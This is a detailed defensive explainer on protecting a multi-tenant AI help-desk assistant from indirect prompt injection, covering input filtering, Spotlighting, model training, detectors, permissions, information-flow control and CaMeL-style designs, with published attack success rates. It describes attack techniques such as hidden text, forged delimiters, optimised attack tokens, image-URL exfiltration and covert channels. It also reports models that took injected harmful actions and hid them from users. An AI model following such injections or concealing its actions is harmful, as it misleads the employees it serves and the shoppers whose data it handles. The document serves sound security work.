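The system prompt ranks last, even though it reaches every tenant's sessions, because only people who can already change the product can write it. If the vendor moved the prompt to a web page that product managers could edit, someone with no access to customers' tickets could write instructions for every session. The system prompt would then have the worst outcome on the list and should rank first.

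## Controls on the text the model reads

The help desk has to read tickets, so its highest-ranked channel must stay open. The vendor has more choice about the other seven segments that outsiders can write to. The table lists eight kinds of control over what the model reads, from strongest to weakest.

| Control | What it changes | Writers it stops | Cost to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the channel | The text never reaches the model | Everyone who writes through that channel | The assistant can't answer questions that need the text |
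| Return only the fields a task needs | The tool passes on a short list of fields | Everyone who writes to the other fields | Each new use of a field needs a code change |
| Convert free text to fixed formats | A writer can influence a value but can't supply a sentence | Everyone, apart from that influence | Unusual cases lose their detail |
| Restrict who can write | Fewer people can write to the source | The people it excludes | Contributing becomes slower or less open |
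| Strip hidden content | The model reads only what a person would see | Writers who need to hide their text | Useful invisible text disappears too |
| Label provenance | The prompt tells the model where each segment came from | Nobody reliably | Longer prompts and sometimes worse answers |
| Train the model to rank instructions by source | The model gives less weight to instructions in data | Nobody reliably | Fewer models to choose from |
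| Screen text with a detector | Software flags or blocks suspicious text | Writers whose text resembles known attacks | False alarms and delay |

Microsoft classes its own defences against indirect injection as deterministic if they guarantee that a particular attack will fail, and probabilistic if they only make it less likely to succeed. Removing channels and fields, enforcing fixed formats and restricting who can write text are deterministic, because ordinary code enforces them before the model runs. Stripping hidden content is deterministic only for the kinds of hiding that the code looks for. Labels, training and detectors are probabilistic.

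### Removing channels and fields

The shopper's delivery note reaches the model in the order record and again in the refund result. An employee deciding on a refund needs the order date, the price and the refund history, so the connector can pass on only those fields. With the note removed from both places, outsiders can write to six of the twelve segments instead of eight. Rewording the note doesn't help an attacker, because the model never receives it.

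The code should list the fields to keep. If it listed the fields to drop instead, text from any field the shop added later, such as a gift-message box, would enter the model's context by default.

An employee can still read the note on the order page to find out where the courier left a table, but the assistant can't answer that question for them.

The display name can also be removed from the model's context. The model can write a placeholder in the greeting, and ordinary code can insert the real name after the model finishes. That takes ticket fields off the outsiders' list and leaves five segments. However, the model then can't notice a problem with the name, such as a company name where a person's should be.

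### Fixed formats and fewer writers

A shopper can write anything in a complaint. Converting the complaint into one of five refund reasons before the model reads it limits the shopper's input to at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

The help desk can make the conversion by having the shopper pick a reason from a menu, or by having a separate model call with no tools read the complaint and return one of the five reasons, with code that rejects any other output. As with the triage agent, an injection could still change which reason comes back, but it couldn't add an instruction. A complaint about a strange smell might fit none of the five reasons, so the menu needs an "other" option that sends the ticket to an employee.

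Some fields that look fixed can still carry instructions. For example, a name field that accepts 40 letters and spaces has room for a short instruction, so the code has to check each value against a list or a strict pattern.

Restricting who can write to a source suits sources that don't need to be open. If the vendor turns off automatic publishing, employees have to write the help articles themselves, but outsiders can put text into one fewer segment of the context. They can still reach the ticket body, past summaries, saved memory and ticket-search results. All four carry text from tickets, which the assistant has to read to do its job.

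Restricting who can open a ticket would help much less. If the retailer accepted tickets only from people with an order, it would turn away shoppers with questions before buying, and an attacker could still open a ticket by buying a cheap candle. The restriction also wouldn't stop an employee who misuses the article editor, or an outsider with that employee's password.

### Hidden text

An attacker may want the model to read text that the employee doesn't see. Microsoft's examples are white text on a white background and non-printing characters. The help desk can counter these by extracting only the text that would be visible on the screen and deleting non-printing characters.

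Cleaning matters most for web pages, where Khodayari and colleagues found most injections in parts that a browser doesn't display. But the cleaning code should keep the page's headings and sections, because that structure probably helps a model resist injections.

Some invisible content is useful. Image descriptions help an assistant that can't process images, and a hidden spreadsheet column may contain the figure an employee is asking about. Persian and several Indian scripts use non-printing characters to join or separate letters, so deleting all non-printing characters damages ordinary text in those scripts.

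Cleaning the text doesn't stop an attacker who writes instructions in plain view. Microsoft points out that even a plain text file can contain an injection. A busy employee may not read the third paragraph of a long complaint, so the attacker may not need to hide anything.

### Provenance labels and Spotlighting

The text that survives these controls still has to reach the model. The application can at least tell the model where it came from.

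Spotlighting is Microsoft's technique for marking outside text. It changes both the outside text and the system prompt, which tells the model how to recognise the marked text and not to follow instructions in it. Microsoft describes three modes, shown here on the words "cracked table":

| Mode | What the application does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a randomised marker before and after the text | `<<k7Q cracked table k7Q>>` |
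| Datamarking | Puts a special character throughout the text | `cracked^table` |
| Encoding | Rewrites the text in a standard code, here base64 | `Y3JhY2tlZCB0YWJsZQ==` |

The delimiter is random so that a shopper can't guess it and type it in a complaint to make the rest of the complaint look like text that comes after the ticket. With datamarking, the model doesn't have to keep track of where a long document began. Of the three methods, encoding makes the outside text look least like the surrounding instructions, but base64 adds a third to the number of characters, and a weaker model may decode it badly.

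A provenance label can be more specific than "outside text". The help desk can use its map of writers to label one segment "shopper, contact form" and another "this tenant's employees". Code has to add the label when it assembles the prompt and remove anything inside the segment that imitates a label, because otherwise a shopper could type a "manager" label.

However the application labels the text, the model has to interpret the complaint to summarise it, including any instructions it contains. The rule against following those instructions is another sentence in the same context, and the model might not apply it, as with Tenet's coding agents. The label is more dependable when ordinary code outside the model uses it to determine which tools are available to the session.

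### Training models to rank instructions

Model providers also train models to weight instructions by their source, which is how OpenAI gets its models to follow its levels of authority. OpenAI's method is closed, but Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) say in *May I have your Attention?* that it works on the same principles as two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign.

Both reserve special tokens to separate instructions from data, and a filter deletes those tokens from outside text so that an attacker can't forge the separation. They differ in the training:

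- StruQ trains a model on ordinary examples, in which it follows a legitimate instruction, mixed with examples that have a second instruction planted in the data, which it learns to ignore.
- SecAlign starts from a model that already follows instructions. It trains the model on preferences, so that following the trusted instruction becomes more likely than following the planted one.

Handwritten attacks succeeded close to 0% of the time against both. Pandya and colleagues then used software to search for the attack text. They assumed the strongest possible attacker, one who has the model's weights and knows the entire context. The attack text had to make the model begin its answer with a fixed word, and they tested this on 40 examples, each an instruction with accompanying data.

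Their search tried 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 per example. The table gives the share of examples in which the attack broke SecAlign, by the number of tokens the search could add around the planted instruction.

| Added tokens | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 75% |
| 25 | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 72.5% | 82.5% |

StruQ did worse. With 20 added tokens, an older search method and the new one together succeeded on 31 of the 40 examples on Llama-3 and 38 on Mistral.

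These are small models, and making one print a word is easier than making an agent issue a refund. The attacker is also assumed to have the model's weights, which is unrealistic for a closed model because only the provider has them. But if the vendor runs an open-weight model, anyone can download the same weights and search for a working attack on their own computer before sending the help desk a ticket. SecAlign's original tests used 20 attack tokens, and a shopper's complaint has room for hundreds.

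### Why marking and training don't enforce a boundary

A model chooses each token from a probability distribution:

P(next token | x₁, …, xₙ; Θ) = softmax(fₙW)

The tokens in the context are x₁ to xₙ, and Θ is the model's weights. The model combines the context into a list of numbers, fₙ, and the matrix W turns that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the scores into probabilities, all above zero.

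Spotlighting changes the model's input tokens, and training changes its weights. Both can make the first token of a harmful tool call much less probable, but they can't rule it out for every text an attacker might write. Always choosing the most probable token doesn't solve this, because the attacker then only has to find text that makes the harmful token the most probable one.

The context influences fₙ through attention, which gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. A mask strictly prevents a token from drawing on any later token, but nothing similar separates the system prompt from the ticket. Pandya and colleagues exploited this by searching for tokens that drew the model's attention to the planted instruction and away from everything else.

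A designer could mask the ticket completely, but then the assistant couldn't read it, which amounts to removing the channel.

### Detectors

A detector is separate software that reads text before the main model does and estimates whether it contains an injection. Microsoft offers one called Prompt Shields, a classifier that the company trained on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating. The application has to decide what to do with flagged text.

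How the application handles flagged tickets matters because most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose the help desk receives 50,000 tickets a day and five contain an injection. A detector that catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary tickets would raise about 255 alarms a day, about 250 of them false. If the application rejected flagged tickets, about 250 shoppers a day would wrongly get no answer. It would be less disruptive to turn the assistant off for those tickets and have employees answer them.

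A prompt-injection classifier cannot identify who wrote a piece of text, and it detects only the kinds of attack it has learned to recognise. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email. An attacker can also split a prompt injection over several tickets, as researchers did against Salesforce's Einstein, so the classifier should check the assembled context as well as each ticket on arrival.

Lists of forbidden phrases are weaker still. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns that there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. Microsoft has developed TaskTracker, which analyses a model's internal activity instead of its text, but a vendor can use that approach only if it has access to that activity.

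### Whether anyone can fix prompt injection

David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which published that article on 8 December 2025. The article gives the NCSC's position that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection, a database attack in which an outsider's text runs as a command. A language model only predicts the next token and doesn't distinguish instructions from data. Marking data, training models and detecting attacks are all attempts to add that distinction.

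David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. Buyers should be wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection.

Damianakis and Psounis write that the field broadly regards prompt injection as containable but not solvable, and that OpenAI has publicly said the same.

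The Decoder's news report *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* comes closest to dissenting. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. VentureBeat reports that for the previous model, Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional testers attack 129 web environments that it had kept out of the model's training.

None of the attacks in the 129 scenarios succeeded, which is impressive. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers choose their scenarios, so any such estimate is too optimistic. Opus 5 sometimes failed on a wider benchmark in the same month.

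A good score can't refute the NCSC's argument, which is about how models work, but it can make the argument matter less. A vendor might reasonably accept a very low rate of successful attacks on an assistant that only drafts replies, but reject the same rate for one that can send every customer's records to a stranger.

### Success rates in a public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition that the security company Gray Swan held with AI companies and British and American government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

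Each participant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email or a comment in code. They could read the whole conversation beforehand, knew which action they had to make the model take, and could see its response before trying again. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model took the harmful action and kept it out of its final answer to the user.

| Environment | Success per attempt |
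|---|---|
| Tools, such as shopping, finance and healthcare functions | 4.82% |
| A computer's screen, mouse and keyboard | 3.13% |
| Coding | 2.51% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 0.5% of about 12,000. Even so, participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, or about a third.

A model with SecAlign training was also tested, and it did worse than the Claude and GPT models. The attackers were people who couldn't see its weights, so the test was closer to a help desk's situation than the earlier laboratory attack was.

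A shopper knows much less than these participants did, and Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The rates may be too low for wrongful refunds, though, because a shopper who wants a refund may not care whether the employee notices afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those.

### Rates in system cards

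Model providers publish test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. The table lists recent rates from Anthropic's cards, as the press and security sites reported them.

| Model | Environment | Attacker | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | "Very strong" attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | Repeated attack | 200 | 0% |
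| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | Same attack | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | Same attack | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, no safeguards | Software that adapts its attacks | 1 | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with safeguards | Software that adapts its attacks | 1 | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 mixed scenarios | 1,130 prepared attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.5% / 5.5% |
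| Claude Opus 5 | 28 mixed scenarios | 1,130 prepared attacks | 1 / 15 | 0.2% / 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 28 mixed scenarios | 1,130 prepared attacks | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 28 mixed scenarios | 1,130 prepared attacks | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 28 mixed scenarios | 1,130 prepared attacks | 15 | 20.8% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures and the Opus 4.8 coding figures come from VentureBeat. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the rates for the mixed scenarios, and TechFeed describes the benchmark behind them, which covers coding, tools and graphical interfaces.

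The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test. On a single attempt, Opus 4.8 failed 14 times as often against the software that adapts its attacks as against the prepared attacks, although part of that gap may come from the different environments. Opus 4.6 never failed in coding but usually failed eventually in a graphical interface. For a help-desk vendor, the most relevant results come from tests that use tools like its own and an attacker who adapts.

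The rates for OpenAI's models in this table come from Anthropic's card. Anthropic stood to benefit from the comparison, but Gray Swan and the British and American institutes helped develop the benchmark, so the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is probably more than a marketing claim.

These rates go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic released two more models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

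A vendor also has to check every model it uses. The help desk's summarising job, whose output enters later sessions, might run on a cheaper model than the assistant. In the competition, the cheapest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, failed in 1.3% of attempts, against 0.5% for Opus 4.5. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 4.5's successor, Haiku 5.5, has improved considerably.

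### Why the number of attempts matters

A shopper whose attack fails can open another ticket and try again, so the success rate for one attempt isn't enough to judge the risk. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated readings of a web page. With p = 1%, the chance is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after 100, and 95% after 300. If a better model or a detector cuts p to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to get back to 63%. That is a real gain if the vendor limits how many tickets one person can open, but a small one if a script can send 1,000 overnight. Repeated attempts can also reveal the attacker. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine the attack.

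Real attempts are rarely independent, and the Opus 4.5 results show that the formula can overestimate the success rate of repeated attempts. Starting from 4.7% for one attempt, it predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. For example, if each attempt succeeds 2% of the time on half of all tasks and never on the other half, the average success rate for one attempt is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds on a randomly chosen task is only 43%.

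The formula errs in the other direction when attackers learn. In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts over thousands of tries. For several models they rose faster at one stage, possibly because participants had found a method and reused it. One template, with minor changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, those that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time, and those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

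This is a particular problem for a multi-tenant product, because every tenant's assistant uses the same model and nearly the same prompt. An attacker might need 100 tickets to get one wrongful refund from the furniture retailer. The text that worked could then succeed about half the time against the kitchen supplier, even though the chance calculated from the formula would still be 1%.

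## Controls on what the model can do

A model that follows a shopper's instructions still can't issue a refund by itself. It outputs a request to use a tool, and the vendor's code either runs or rejects it. That code can apply limits that hold regardless of what text is in the model's context.

### Permissions and arguments

The tools should run with the permissions of the employee who is asking, inside that employee's tenant. The refund service then applies the trainee's $50 limit instead of the shared account's $200. Microsoft counts fine-grained permissions as a deterministic defence, because an indirect injection relies on the application having the same access as its user.

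Limiting the model to the user's permissions helps little when the user has broad access. AppOmni's ServiceNow agents ran with an administrator's permissions, as designed, and still leaked a restricted ticket. The help desk can therefore give a session less access than the employee has. When an employee opens the assistant on one ticket, the session could cover only that ticket, its requester's orders and the help articles. To compare similar tickets, the employee would start a wider session, which could exclude the email and refund tools.

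The service behind each tool should also check every argument in the model's request:

| Tool | Argument | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket search | Tenant | Code takes it from the signed-in session |
| Ticket search | Search words | Any text, but the search covers only tickets the session can open |
| Email | Recipient | The ticket's requester or a colleague |
| Refund | Order | It must belong to the requester |
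| Refund | Amount | At most the price paid minus earlier refunds, and within the employee's limit |
| Refund | Destination | Code uses the original payment method |

Tool arguments are safest when the model doesn't supply them. For example, a prompt injection can't redirect a refund to another card if the refund tool has no field for a card.

A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. If an attacker's text works in 500 tickets, refunds of $50 add up to $25,000, and no single refund looks odd. The refund service also needs a cap for each order and a daily cap for each tenant. It has to reserve the money before paying, because otherwise two simultaneous requests could both pass the check against the same remaining allowance.

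These checks work only if the model's requests cannot bypass them. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) points out that checking arguments does not create a real barrier if the agent's software can still call the payment system directly. In the paper's design, only a separate program, the executor, can take outside actions. The agent proposes an action, and a policy engine approves that exact request, including the recipient, the caller and the session. The executor then recomputes a keyed digest of the request and refuses to act if anything has changed since the approval or if the agent is reusing an old approval.

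Ma and Schmid tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with 629 attack cases. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, attack success fell from 31.5% to 0.6%, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. They don't claim that the user wanted every action the policy allows. If the policy allows any refund under $50, the executor will also pay fraudulent refunds under that amount.

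### Links, images and replies

EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both sent data out through an image URL. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak of this kind, Microsoft blocked the technique, so it fails regardless of what the model outputs. Microsoft also blocks some untrusted links.

The help-desk assistant doesn't need to write image addresses, so the application can remove all of them. For links, the model can output the number of a help article, and code can build the address from it. Any other address can appear as plain text that the employee can't click. If the vendor must allow some outside sites, its list should leave out any service that fetches or redirects to other addresses, because EchoLeak used such a service to get past an approved list. Someone also has to check that the listed domains still belong to the companies the vendor approved.

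Ticket replies are harder to control, because sending them is part of the assistant's job. If a shopper's instructions make the assistant put another shopper's address in a reply, the reply still passes the recipient check, because the attacker is the ticket's requester. To stop this, the code must also check whose data the reply contains.

Data can leak without a message. An attacker who can observe whether a tool ran learns one bit each time. Microsoft calls this a covert channel. For example, a shopper might get the assistant to issue a small refund only if another customer's order cost more than $1,000, then learn whether it did by checking for the refund. Limits on refunds slow this leak but don't stop it.

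### What a person has to see before approving

Where Microsoft can't sufficiently detect or block a harmful action, it relies on the user's explicit consent. Copilot in Outlook, for example, can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it.

Suppose a screen asks an employee, "The assistant wants to complete this customer's refund. Allow?" The employee has no way to spot a wrongful refund from that question. A useful screen shows the facts that would differ if something were wrong:

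| What the screen shows | What the employee can catch |
|---|---|
| The amount, the price paid and earlier refunds | An excessive or repeated refund |
| The full recipient address, marked if new | A redirected email |
| The complete message and its attachments | Another shopper's details |
| People who would see this data for the first time | A leak inside an ordinary-looking reply |
| The employee's own request, and who wrote the other text the assistant read | An action that nobody at the retailer asked for |

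Ordinary code should fill in the approval screen from the request it will execute. If the model writes the explanation, a shopper can influence it, perhaps by getting the model to claim that a manager has already agreed. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that attackers may manipulate what people see in approval prompts. It suggests showing the data's origin and security labels, which attackers can't alter, but leaves the design of the screen to future work.

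People may also stop reading the approval screen. Sources warn about this problem, approval fatigue, more than they measure it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) write in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that confirmation prompts can cause fatigue and expose people to social engineering. Microsoft says that human approval "erodes vigilance". Neither gives an error rate or a number of prompts after which people stop checking. Invariant Labs does describe behaviour, observing that many users set their agents to always allow tool calls, but it gives no figure either.

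There is still good reason to expect the problem. Suppose a tenant's employees ask 400 questions a day and a tenth of them lead to a confirmation. If one confirmation in 10,000 is malicious, the employees will see a malicious one about every 250 days, after thousands that were fine. The vendor should ask for confirmation only when an action is unusual. Microsoft suggests asking when an action would reveal information to somebody who didn't already have access to it, which requires the software to track who may read what.

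### Information-flow control

Information-flow control does this tracking by attaching labels to each piece of data. Every result inherits the labels of its inputs, and a rule outside the model checks the labels before each action. The labels can be as simple as "trusted" and "private", but Costa and colleagues also describe a version that uses sets of people, which suits a multi-tenant product better.

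Let W(x) be everyone who could have written x, and R(x) everyone who may read it. If the model produces a result from x and y, then

W(result) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

R(result) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

The first line is the copying rule from the map of writers. The set of readers shrinks because the result may reveal both inputs, so only people allowed to read both can read the result.

Suppose the assistant reads Dana's ticket about a cracked table and Omar's about a late sofa. Dana and the retailer's staff may read the first, and Omar and the staff may read the second. Only the staff may read a draft that the model writes after reading both. The application sends a message to a set of recipients Q only if Q ⊆ R(message), where R(message) is the set of people permitted to read it, so it won't send the draft to Dana. This works even if the model rewords Omar's address or includes it by mistake, because the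 application doesn't need to find the address in the text.

The starting value of W for each source comes from the map of writers, and R comes from the product's read permissions. As in the inventory, the labels should be attached to individual fields, not whole tool results. Microsoft has built a prototype that carries such labels in MCP's metadata fields, either for a whole result or for individual parts. Clients that don't understand the labels can ignore them, but then nothing enforces the rule.

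### The all-writers rule

Labels for readers deal with leaks. For a wrongful refund, the rule has to use the writers, and a strict version follows from what nobody can know about the model:

1. The model's output can depend on any text in its context C.
2. Nobody can reliably tell which text led to a particular tool call.
3. Any writer in W(C) may therefore have caused the call.
4. The call is legitimate only if whoever caused it had the authority to do so.
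5. The application can be sure of that only if every writer in W(C) had the authority.

If P(w) is the set of actions that writer w may cause, the session may take only the actions in

⋂ P(w), over all w in W(C)

Each additional person whose text enters the model's context can shrink the set of actions the model may take, but never enlarge it. When the context contains text from both a manager and a shopper, the model can't take actions that only the manager is authorized to take, whichever of them it is acting for.

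A shopper has no authority to issue refunds or send email from the retailer's account. The help desk loads past summaries, saved memory and help articles into every session, and shoppers can influence all of them, so the rule blocks all refunds and outgoing email even before an employee opens a ticket. The assistant could still search tickets and answer the employee if the vendor treats those actions as harmless, but the employee would have to do everything else by hand.

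Taken literally, the rule would block refunds even with no outsider's text in the context, because the vendor's engineers wrote the system prompt and they have no right to spend the retailer's money. The retailer has to make an exception for the system prompt to use the product.

Costa and colleagues tested a rule close to this one. They gave an ordinary agent one label for its whole context, so reading anything untrusted restricted what it could do afterwards. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed with no attack present. The last column shows results for FIDES, Microsoft's more selective design.

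| Tasks | No checks | One label for the whole context | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The travel agent avoided the drop because the policy let it use many of its tools after reading untrusted text, as long as no private data leaked. The labels recorded only whether text was trusted or untrusted, not who wrote it. A help desk agent would probably do worse under the strict rule than the banking and Slack agents did, because those agents' contexts start without untrusted text.

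### Approved exceptions

A usable product needs exceptions that allow particular actions even when the context contains text from an unauthorised writer. Someone with the authority, such as the retailer's finance manager, should approve the conditions for each exception in advance.

A policy can make an exception when the untrusted text can contribute only a little information. Costa and colleagues add each value's type to its label and rank the types by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries less than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email determine whether the agent adds a meeting to a calendar.

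As with the fixed refund reasons, a yes-or-no answer may still be enough to get a dishonest shopper a refund, so that exception needs evidence the shopper couldn't have written. The finance manager might approve automatic refunds of up to $50 when the shop's records show a delivery in the past 30 days, the courier reported damage, and nobody has refunded the order before. Capping these refunds at a total of $500 a day limits what the retailer can lose through them, whatever an attacker writes.

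An employee's confirmation can also serve as an exception, because an authorised person takes responsibility for one exact request. A reply to a shopper could be sent without confirmation if the shopper is allowed to read everything that went into it. An injection could still put false statements in the reply, so the retailer might allow unconfirmed replies for delivery updates but not for promises of compensation.

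### Separating planning from reading

The other way to make the all-writers rule workable is to keep untrusted text out of the context of the model that chooses the actions. Willison's Dual LLM pattern does this by giving tools only to a model that never reads untrusted text and using a second model, without tools, to read that text.

CaMeL builds on this pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as a planning model that writes a Python program fixing the tool calls and their order, and a quarantined model that processes untrusted data but can't change that order. If an employee asks the assistant to summarise a ticket and email the summary to a manager, the planning model sees only this request. Its program fetches the ticket, has the quarantined model summarise it and sends the result to the manager. Separate code runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks every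 tool call against a policy. A malicious ticket can corrupt the summary, but it can't change the recipient or add a step that issues a refund.

In FIDES, the planning model chooses each step after seeing the previous result instead of fixing the whole plan in advance, but code hides any field whose label would restrict the context. The planner might see an order's number and date, with a variable name in place of the shopper's note. It can pass the variable to a tool without reading the note, have a quarantined model answer a question about the note, or reveal the note, which restricts the context. This helps with tasks whose next step depends on the data's contents, such as refunds. Such tasks made up 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks.

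*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) presents a simpler approach, SAMOS, which does not change the model or its planning. SAMOS routes all MCP calls through a gateway. The developer or administrator labels each tool by whether it reads and writes confidential data, and the gateway tracks the session's confidentiality level. In the GitHub attack described earlier, the gateway blocks the agent when it tries to open a private repository after reading a public issue.

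| | CaMeL | FIDES | SAMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Untrusted text can't change the planned sequence of calls, and every call meets the policy | Data doesn't flow directly anywhere the policy forbids | No call breaks the session's confidentiality rule |
| Main assumptions | The user's request is trustworthy and the policies are correct | The labels and policies are correct, and user messages, system prompts and tool descriptions are trustworthy | The tools behave properly, their labels are correct, and every call uses the gateway |
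| What it leaves open | False text, and leaks through side effects such as errors | False text, and leaks through the choice of tool calls | Harmful actions that reveal nothing private |
| Tasks completed | 77%, against 84% undefended | 50%, against 84% undefended | Not measured |

The CaMeL figures, which Narisetty and colleagues report from its original evaluation, come from OpenAI's o3 model, while the FIDES figures are averages of the GPT-4o results above, so the columns don't show that CaMeL reduces performance less. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%. With its checks on, FIDES stopped every attack that broke the policy.

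FIDES's assumption about tool descriptions fits poorly with a product whose tenants connect outside MCP servers, because the servers' operators write the descriptions. For the assumption to hold, the vendor would have to approve and freeze each description. Microsoft offers FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework and demonstrates it on an agent that sorts GitHub issues. Strangers write those issues, much as shoppers write tickets.

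SAMOS would be easier to add to an existing product, but it would be the least useful for the help desk. Its confidentiality labels don't record who wrote a piece of text, so they wouldn't stop a wrongful refund. It also wouldn't check the ticket body, because the application loads that without using MCP. Ntousakis tested it only on the GitHub case, reports no task-completion rate, and lists the need to label every tool by hand as its main limitation.

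### The adaptive evaluations of June 2026

Most evidence for defences outside the model comes from tests against attacks that predate the defences. Defences inside the model also looked strong on such tests, until adaptive attacks broke most of them. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which uses rules to restrict which tools an agent can call and what arguments it can pass to them. A language model writes the rules for each task, and ordinary code enforces them.

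The attack targeted the model that writes the rules, because that model can loosen them as the agent reads new data. The injected text presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both to run the agent and to write the rules. They paired eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments with every attack goal, and repeated the whole test three times.

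| | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that the wording meant to reassure the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions. A low success rate could therefore reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. One environment had no successful attacks even without Progent, because the small model just answered the user's question. Excluding that environment raises the average success rate to about 39% without Progent and about 6% with it.

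Progent's protection required about 15 times as many model calls per task. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, and their results have not been peer-reviewed. The researchers did not test CaMeL or FIDES.

A broader test, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), also first appeared in June and has since been revised. It tried ten defences on five models, using a language model to improve each attack over six rounds. That model was told only how often the attack succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the success rate against PIGuard, a filter that reads incoming text, rose from 0% with the standard attack to 28.0% with the adaptive one. Against DRIFT, which checks actions against a plan but also uses a model to judge instructions, it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. The adaptive attack succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, so an attacker with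 a better method can do more than LaunchSafe's result suggests.

CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it reduced the completion of ordinary tasks more than any other defence. ROPE and Progent each reduced task completion on AgentDojo by at most seven percentage points. ROPE blocks a call when a sensitive argument comes from untrusted text. Ma and colleagues say that rewording an attack doesn't help against ROPE or CaMeL, as long as the defence's policies are correct.

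Progent reduced task completion much more on *AgentDyn* (2026), a harder benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Two models completed under 7% of tasks with Progent, down from 46.7% and 36.7% without it. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn because it needs extensive policies for each environment. They note that AgentDyn's researchers recorded no successful attacks against CaMeL but also no completed tasks, so the result doesn't show that CaMeL is a useful defence there. AgentDyn's researchers describe their attacks as relatively weak against the latest models and present the benchmark mainly as a test of usefulness.

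How well these controls work also depends on the type of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents that run shell commands and found that simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent gave no measurable security gain. The paper limits that finding to its own versions, but a vendor can't assume that a design which protects email and payment tools will also protect a command line.

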